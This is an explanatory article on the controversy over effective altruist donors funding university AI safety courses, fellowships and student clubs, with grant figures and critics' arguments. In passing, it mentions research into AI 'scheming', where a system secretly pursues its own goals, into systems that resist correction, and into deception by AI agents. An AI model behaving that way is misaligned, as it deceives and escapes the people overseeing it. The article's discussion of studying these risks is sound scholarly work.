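# Philanthropic funding and ideology in university AI safety teaching: the controversy

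## Effective altruist donors and the university teaching they pay for

Since about 2020, donors linked to the effective altruism movement have funded university courses, research posts, student fellowships and campus clubs on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Critics object that the money promotes a particular worldview or recruits students into a movement. Funders and the academics they support reply that the money pays for a subject universities had neglected, and that the academics decide how to teach it.

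Effective altruism became a political target in 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes several attacks by Trump officials, including the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the US Department of War posted in mid-September. Those attacks concern the regulation of AI companies, while the narrower dispute over teaching is about what donors get when they pay for a course.

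### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with given resources. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The idea was to compare causes by the lives they save, or the good they do, per dollar. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, still presents it as a simple question about how to do the most good with the resources we have in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). The philosopher Alice Crary describes it as a programme for rationalising charitable giving in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). Much of the dispute over teaching repeats this disagreement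 about whether EA is a question anyone might ask or a method that students have already adopted when they take up the question.

EA has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that the movement's members were mostly male, white, left-leaning and highly educated, with an average age of 32.

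Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The usual argument has three premises: people who will live later matter as much as people alive today, there could be vastly more of them, and our actions can change how their lives go. Many people accept the first two but doubt the third, since forecasts over centuries have a poor record. When Coefficient Giving invited academics to propose courses, it roughly defined longtermism as giving "significant attention" to long-term consequences, a much weaker claim than that the far future outweighs everything else. Many effective altruists who give to malaria charities are not longtermists.

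An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Funders often use a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for events that do serious harm worldwide. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. Longtermists consider an existential catastrophe far worse, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Few academic centres study such risks together. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) profiles two, at Cambridge and Chicago, where researchers work on nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and AI.

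### Why many effective altruists put AI first

The step from funding bed nets to funding AI work follows from expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Research that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 or so of the roughly eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in this dispute, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation took up AI about ten years ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

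The argument also depends on two further beliefs. Many adherents think that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds methods to keep it obedient to human instructions and values, as Forlini puts it. They also believe that a dollar does more where few others are spending, and a decade ago almost nobody funded this work. The weak point in the argument is the probability. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, and when the stakes are large enough, even a poorly grounded estimate will dominate the calculation.

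The donors have since come to believe the danger is closer. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking on AI and biosecurity writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing rapid progress in capabilities and the rise of AI agents that write software.

Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, told eNCA that he at first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was wrong.

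### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from AI systems, though in this dispute the term often means work on catastrophic and existential risk. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. AI ethics studies present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses.

In an AI ethics course, students might test whether a system that screens job applications rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and look into what the workers who labelled its training data earned. Students in an AI safety course would be more likely to ask whether a far more capable system, trained by similar methods, might pursue a goal its designers never chose and resist correction. Unreliable systems are a problem for both fields, but the fields differ on which harms deserve scarce attention, and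 each has its own literature and experts.

A student who takes only one course on the dangers of AI will probably come away with whichever account of them the course adopts. Coefficient Giving's call for course proposals named alignment, "especially potential existential risks", along with the economic effects of human-level AI, biological catastrophe, effective altruism and longtermism. It did not name discrimination, surveillance or labour, though the foundation said it would consider other topics and would welcome critical perspectives.

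### The donors

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these donors. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and most of the grants below date from that time. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In an account published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna explains that the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff and instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to set up a separate research project that other donors could also use. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it changed its name to reflect this wider group of donors, who gave over $200 million in 2025.

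The foundation is linked to EA, but more loosely than critics sometimes suppose. Berger told Smith that the EA label carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. He also said that the foundation pays for much of the movement's infrastructure and that EA's goal is "pretty core" to the foundation's work.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the small grantmaking platform Manifund updated in November 2026, the fund's main round for 2026 came to $63.1 million across 115 grants. Tallinn supplied $34.1 million, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor this year, supplied the other $29.0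 million. The movement's best-known alternative to Coefficient therefore now gets nearly half its money from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient.

EA Funds collects donations from many people and has specialists distribute them. Its Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, mostly in small grants to individuals and new projects. Giving fell to about $1.2 million in 2025. In August 2026 EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

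The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived funder. Torres (2026), a fierce critic of EA, recounts in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, met MacAskill over lunch in 2012. Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for longtermist projects. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The EA movement had grown steadily until the collapse, which damaged it badly. A charity director told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Manifund's estimates of AI safety giving show that they still rely too heavily on one funder in that field. The OpenAI Foundation, which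 is not an EA donor, is included for comparison.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation financed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to very wealthy donors | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund of Tallinn, now also of Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
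| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |

### How the money reaches students

A course development grant pays an academic to design and teach a new university course. It can cover summer salary or a teaching buyout, which releases the academic from other classes. In August 2023, for example, the University of Utah received $31,773 for Daniel Brown to develop a course on human-AI alignment, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*.

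Other grants ranged from $15,524 to $110,000. The smallest went to the University of Washington in July 2022 for a course on the philosophy of AI (Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*), and the largest went to Michael Specter that September to teach two courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*). Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for a course on computation and humanity's future, and the University of Southern California $33,000 for one on longtermism. The aggregator Longterm Wiki lists $27,555 for a Princeton seminar (*Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*) and about $23,245 for a University of Pavia course on law and ethics (*University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development*).

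Those seven grants total about $299,000. Coefficient Giving, which has since closed the programme, lists 17 past grantees or teams. If the other ten received similar amounts, the programme cost around $700,000. Only five of the 17 courses are plainly about AI, judging by their titles and descriptions. Eight are about effective altruism or longtermism, so "AI safety teaching" is too narrow a description of what the programme funded.

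A donor may fund a standing student-education centre that offers research projects, speakers and career advice as well as classes. The clearest case is a two-year grant of $1.5 million to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in January 2021 (Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*).

The physicist Daniel Holz founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which runs a ten-week summer fellowship for undergraduate and graduate students to do independent research. More than 100 students have taken part since 2022, according to Physics Today, on subjects including nuclear winter, the detection of pandemics in wastewater, and deception by AI agents. In 2025 the university offered each fellow $7,500 with free housing and meals, or $9,500 without.

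Open Philanthropy has backed the fellowship from the start:

- In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $207,000 over 18 months, when the programme still called itself the Chicago School of Existential Risk.
- In May 2023 it added $285,000, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program*.
- In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $301,800.
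- In May 2025 the university received $244,728, one of a pair of grants worth $380,800 (Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*). The rest went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also in support of the laboratory.

The university's share comes to just over $1 million. The donor filed the 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the EA community" and the later ones under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The 2025 money came through a call for work on risks from transformative AI. In 2025 the university's notice still listed pathogens and climate-induced migration among the research topics, but by the next year an advertisement on an EA opportunities board, *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, described a programme on AI safety, nuclear security or their intersection. The timing is consistent with donor influence,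 but the laboratory's own judgement about what matters, or what students want, would explain the change equally well.

XLab has other backers. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published details of a $380,000 grant for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer programme, with the eventual aim of creating a minor in existential risk studies (Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023)).

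**Research posts and projects.** Research grants are larger than the teaching grants above. Open Philanthropy lists $3.6 million in 2025 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and impacts, which exceeds the total of those teaching grants, and $5.4 million to the University of Oxford for its AI Governance Initiative. Research money reaches students indirectly, through the doctoral students a laboratory can afford and the subjects its staff learn. Sometimes it temporarily reduces teaching. Good Ventures lists a grant of $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University that paid for course buyouts so that Professor Anqi Liu could prepare to work on AI safety.

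Dated grants to individual student clubs are much harder to identify. At Chicago, undergraduates run an AI safety group within XLab that hosts speakers, organises research groups and offers its own fellowship. Jo Jiao, who helped start it, told Physics Today that the group tries to interest students in AI safety and "help them orient their careers". The grant notices for XLab describe the summer fellowship but list no separate sum for the club.

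Coefficient's current call for "capacity-building" proposals covers groups, events and mentorship. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. According to Manifund, BlueDot makes quick grants of up to $20,000 for AI safety and biosecurity work, including community events. A student organiser could receive one of these grants without the money passing through a university's accounts.

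### The scale of the funding, and the part that goes to teaching

The broadest count of AI safety funding comes from Trace, a database that Manifund compiles from funders' published lists, tax filings and, for the FTX Future Fund, an archived copy of the fund's website. It covers about $2.8 billion since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. The total is approximate because software assigned most of the cause labels and Manifund's staff estimated amounts for funders who do not report their giving.

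Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (spending to increase the number and skills of people in a field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects the figure to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, is the total of two of the foundation's funds, which do not exactly match those three categories.

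Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA's reporter that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. That fits past giving, but it is less clearly true now. Smith reports that Coefficient is on course to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it for AI.

Identifiable teaching grants make up very little of this funding. The seven course grants, the Stanford grant and the four Chicago grants total about $2.8 million over roughly five years. That is about half of one percent of the $519 million Coefficient committed to AI in 2024 and 2025 alone.

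That share is a minimum, and the true one could be several times higher. Funders and databases sort grants by cause, such as AI or biosecurity, and seldom by activity. Field-building grants cover university courses along with conferences, office space and career advice. A research grant may pay for a doctoral student's training without listing it, and the public records have gaps. No one can calculate a defensible percentage from these data. A small share of a donor's budget can still have a large effect on a campus, since $30,000 can determine whether a department offers a course at all.

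Much more money may come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a figure in EA's early days, though he now distances himself from the movement. Many employees also hold shares, but most cannot sell or give away the bulk of them until spring 2027.

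Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading US AI companies could generate $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, or about $37 billion a year if donors spent a tenth annually. Fortune (2026) reports a lower estimate from Forbes, a flow of roughly $300 billion over several years. For comparison, charitable giving in the United States totaled $617 billion in 2025.

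These figures depend on share prices holding and on people keeping their pledges, and few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Critics such as Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expect the movement to gain a great deal. Coefficient is already enlarging the organisations it supports so that they can absorb new money. But Berger told Smith that he has "basically no idea" how much will pass through his foundation, because individual donors will make their own choices. None of the estimates includes a separate figure for universities.

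## The criticism that donor money narrows what counts as AI safety

People who work on AI safety do not agree on what the term covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. Work to fix a hiring program that rejects qualified women would count. But they argue that this definition is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

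How AI safety is defined affects law as well as teaching. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other.

Critics of effective altruism largely blame its donors for the spread of the narrower meaning. The best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Soon after FTX collapsed, Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement's ideology had come to drive the AI research agenda, and that this had led to a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

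Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes events that support part of this criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of that grant say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

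Applied to universities, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.
2. Those donors share a set of beliefs about existential risk and the long-term future.
3. They fund people who accept that way of framing the problem.
4. Universities therefore study and teach a narrower subject than the word "safety" suggests.

The argument works even if no donor ever looks at a syllabus, because it requires only that donors' funding choices influence which subjects get taught.

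### How few donors there are

The claim about donors is largely right for philanthropy. Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023, and write that this money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Philanthropic funding was still concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient gave more than three times as much as the next three funders combined, according to Manifund's figures.

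*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field that runs to June 2026, concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It counts $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. But the underlying count is too incomplete to support that conclusion. It includes about $335 million in itemised grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

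The same community may also have helped create some of the public funding. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies AI safety as a social movement. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Overthink, she said that the field had helped bring about National Science Foundation grant pools of around $20 million, which then passed through traditional institutions.

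AI companies are a bigger exception. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and nonprofits now do much of the safety research that universities might once have done. That does not help an academic who wants outside money for a new course. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so the academic will probably apply to the donors the critics have in mind.

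### What the donors believe

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the beliefs behind this funding belong to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They criticize the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match or exceed humans at most tasks. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind this project go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the movement's discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

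Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains that the acronym began as a convenience, because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements and listing every connection became unmanageable. Its example is Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

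Campos and Schiff tell a similar history without the accusation. In their account, transhumanists who hoped for a "post-human" future founded the first organisations to study AI risk. A "rationalist" subculture then grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the web forum LessWrong, and effective altruists gained influence there from the early 2010s.

This ancestry may not explain much about the present. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. People can take up a movement's questions without its prejudices, and the origin of a worry about AI is not evidence that the worry is mistaken. Some of the movements also oppose each other. Torres says that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have nearly identical visions of the future. But effective altruists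 pay for courses on the dangers of AI, while effective accelerationists regard such warnings as an obstacle, so their shared vision is a poor guide to what either group would want students to learn.

Alice Crary's criticism bears more directly on universities because it concerns her own discipline. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, written after FTX collapsed, she challenges the reasoning that leads longtermists to prioritize preventing extinction. They assume that a neutral observer could measure wellbeing and compare it across people and centuries. They also assume that each extra person with a good enough life makes the world better.

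Crary rejects the neutral standpoint this reasoning starts from. She argues that nobody can understand an injustice without knowing the history and institutions that produced it, and that an abstract measure of wellbeing leaves these out. She concludes that population ethics, which asks how to value possible future people, rests on a mistake, and that philosophers should show how its puzzles arise from that mistake instead of trying to solve them.

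Crary then argues that longtermism, a view she considers very weak, has done so well because it suits rich donors, since it leaves alone the economic arrangements that made them rich. She points out that the FTX Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar items at organisations connected with MacAskill. If Crary is right, a donor who funds a course on longtermism, as Open Philanthropy has, is funding the teaching of false problems.

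Philosophers were arguing about future populations long before these donors appeared, so money cannot explain why the subject exists, though it may explain why a department offers a course on it this year instead of one on, for example, reparations. Crary also reports that Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment and would rather focus on poverty. The movement behind the money therefore agrees less about the far future than her argument suggests.

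### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

The most detailed evidence about the community's beliefs comes from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in First Monday by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. The paper examines how people concerned with AI safety built and sustained an epistemic culture, which is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe.

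Ahmed told Overthink that the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund to see who did this work. They then examined four parts of the community's life, which Princeton CITP, the university centre where they carried out the project, lists in a seminar notice:

- **Online community-building.** This includes web forums and career advice. The career organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and directed readers to jobs in AI safety on that basis.
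- **AI forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.
- **AI safety research.** Members post much of it on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for work on questions the community considers important.

The study concludes that these practices reinforce one another and tie moral convictions to factual claims. For example, researchers who expect dangerous AI soon may consider academic review too slow and publish instead on a forum where most readers share their forecast. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the study to propose a code of conduct for the field, highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of a monoculture.

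The study describes universities both as places where people enter the community and as places where its members end up. It opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and later takes a job at a company that builds language models. It also reports that academic research groups had begun to attract sizable donations. Ahmed told Overthink that students were asking for courses on alignment and forming campus groups. Some of the pressure for new courses therefore came from students, although donors had funded some of the groups where students met these ideas.

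A descriptive study of one community can show how its members share ideas, but not that donors caused them to hold those ideas. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as AI ethics, which has its own canon, conferences and funders. Readers therefore cannot tell whether AI safety is unusually close-knit, and a close community can still be right about the risks. None of the four sites in the study was a classroom. Starting from a donor's list of grants is a good way to find people who received money, but it misses unsuccessful applicants, who matter most to a claim about exclusion.

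Ahmed has since interviewed members of the community, and she presented preliminary findings in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025). Although she is critical of the field, she had already told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Campos and Schiff, who repeat the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", also describe deep disagreements inside it over whether OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or increase it, and whether governments should pause AI development. Members do share the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one is urgent, and the critics' argument requires only that much agreement.

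### Whether critics can get funded

Donors openly select for that belief. A member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team's job is roughly to increase the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes. The team has funded university groups, among other projects. A foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes will naturally look for people who share that goal, just as a cancer charity funds people who want to cure cancer. The harder cases are scholars who take the same risks seriously but reject the usual way of thinking about them.

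Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and both considered the study of global catastrophes vital. But in *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing methods were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". In the 2024 book version, they explain that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, and that the definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. They argue that a small group has therefore defined a risk to humanity using assumptions and values that most people do not share.

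In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether they should publish the paper, and whether EA funders might then refuse to support them and their institutions. She called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written.

Fear of losing a grant is weaker evidence than an actual refusal, and the paper did appear. But fear can narrow a field even if no grant is refused. A junior researcher who expects to lose a job over criticism may choose another topic, and nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. This can happen without the donor intending it or even knowing about it, as long as a researcher's employer, likely next employer and main source of grants all depend on the same few people.

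Some effective altruists objected to the proposals for more democratic decisions. One argued that allocating grants by consensus would rule out "hits-based giving", in which a donor backs many risky projects in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly, and would make it impossible to find neglected causes. Another pointed out that the movement does not own its donors' money. These are reasonable points about who should choose the grants, but they do not address the fear that Cremer described. A donor could keep full control of its money and still reduce that fear, for example by guaranteeing an institution's funding for several years or setting aside grants for critics. Either step would go further than Open Philanthropy did when it welcomed critical perspectives in its call for courses.

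Social ties make the problem harder to fix. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers, AI company staff and the field's funders often work in the same buildings, and that many are friends or partners. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told the magazine that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. That preference saves time but favours people who already share the community's views. The article is also a small piece of evidence against the criticism, because Transformer published it, with a funding disclosure, even though Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder.

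### Whether the subject has become narrower

The same article describes how AI safety grew apart from academic review. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe interest, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. The community therefore built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Many of its members also think advanced AI is only a few years away. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world", and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

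This speed causes problems. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, often rediscover methods that already exist. Transformer quotes another group of researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare these with studies of ape language some 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted a result were too ready to see it.

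Concern about insularity, though, is a reason to support university grants. If the trouble is that AI safety developed outside universities, paying a professor to teach it brings the subject closer to colleagues who do not share its assumptions. A student club or a private training programme does this much less.

Interpretability is also a useful test of whether donors decide what researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for it to the sentiments of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that grants played a small part. It identifies only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, while the field received about 37 times the research attention that sum would predict. The $1 million figure is probably too low, because a general grant to a laboratory can pay for interpretability without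 naming it. Even so, the example of a leading company and the number of students looking for a promising topic may have mattered more than philanthropy.

Commercial pressure is another possible explanation for the field's narrowness. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. It argues that competition leads companies to put engaging products ahead of wider effects on society, and that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. If this is right, research on harms to the public could shrink even without any influence from donors.

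*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the content of the research. It compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to group the papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, then examined the risks and remedies the papers discussed. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly focused on risks from abilities AI systems might develop. The fields overlapped considerably in their concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

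Some of this difference comes from how the authors collected the papers. The ethics papers all came from two conferences, one of which has fairness in its name. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety, so the authors extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers. Many of those organisations are known for work on catastrophic risk. The authors also left out safety papers about particular applications, such as electrical grids. A broader sample might have shown that safety research covers a wider range of topics. The study shows that the two literatures differ, but it has no data on funding, so it cannot show that donors caused the difference.

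### Present harms and future harms

Many critics care about the definition of AI safety because they think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief that AGI is the key to solving social problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. She told Overthink that policymakers have limited time, and that fears of AI-designed bioweapons had taken energy away from more ordinary regulation. Crary similarly complains that longtermists rank climate change below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone.

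Open Philanthropy responded to this criticism in 2023, after the Washington Post published an article about AI safety on campus. An employee wrote that present harms deserve a robust response, and that worrying about future AI risks no more distracts from them than worrying about a large future rise in sea level distracts from today's storms. The employee also argued that algorithmic bias arises partly because designers find it difficult to make AI systems behave as they intend, and that the same difficulty could cause far worse harms later, so some of the same guardrails might work against both.

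Better alignment methods could help with some harms but not others. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions may reject women although nobody wanted that, and better alignment methods could help. But a face recognition system that accurately picks out protesters is doing what its buyer intended, and alignment research could make it more reliable. Low pay for the workers who label training data is not a malfunction either, and alignment research would do nothing for them.

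Even harms with a common cause can compete for attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between the fields as partly a struggle over scarce attention and funding. This competition is unavoidable in a course, because a week spent on deceptive AI cannot be spent on surveillance.

There is less sign of this narrowing elsewhere. Campos and Schiff say that AI ethics has been unusually successful in attracting policymakers, and that government documents on AI very often contain long sections on ethics. AI safety was also a small part of AI research when the course grants began. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, it accounted for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. The figure comes from a Georgetown centre that has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The donors probably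 would not have spent this money on AI ethics otherwise. Given their other interests, malaria or pandemic prevention seems more likely.

Critical courses on AI also continue alongside the funded ones. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that she was teaching undergraduates a course on critical AI studies. A university that adds a funded course on existential risk to a course like hers gives students more choice than before, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields merely coexist, problems that belong to both can go unaddressed. The critics' argument is strongest at a university with room for only one course on the dangers of AI, because a single grant may determine which course it offers.

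## The criticism that student programs recruit rather than teach

Clubs, student-led seminars and paid fellowships can reach students without a department designing a new course. Critics say donors use these programs as a recruiting pipeline, in which a student comes to an introductory evening with free food, joins a reading group, goes on to a retreat or a paid fellowship, and ends up working in AI safety. At each stage the organisers spend more time on the students who seem most promising, and critics suspect that "promising" often means "already convinced". They also object that newcomers may not realise they are being recruited.

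Funders are open about wanting recruits. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member whose team gave away over $150 million in 2025, argues that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on an important problem nearly doubles the good you could have done alone. It also concedes that such work can do harm, for example by misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences. The dispute is therefore about whether recruiting has replaced teaching or is presented as teaching.

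### Stanford AI Alignment

The Washington Post brought this criticism to a wide audience in July 2023, in a report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. It found that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. Open Philanthropy was paying many of their student leaders. The report's main example was Stanford AI Alignment, which undergraduate Gabriel Mukobi had started the previous summer.

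Mukobi had cared mostly about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He changed his mind after joining Stanford's effective altruism club and seeing how fast AI was improving. He announced the new group in a blog post with a diagram of a tree. The soil was a broad mix of students, and the group would "funnel" the most promising ones through the roots and up the trunk, which represented a pipeline into AI safety careers. Because some people considered the field disreputable, Mukobi wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

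That September he emailed Stanford's student mailing lists to advertise a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. He wrote that people might be rid of disease and poverty if AI shared their values, but that humanity could die out if it did not. The email offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the 30-minute introduction. It did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

The Post also reported that an undergraduate leader on Open Philanthropy's new university fellowship could receive up to $80,000 a year and another $14,500 towards health insurance, while the student group could get up to $100,000 a year for its expenses. According to the Post, the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a talent pipeline to fight rogue AI.

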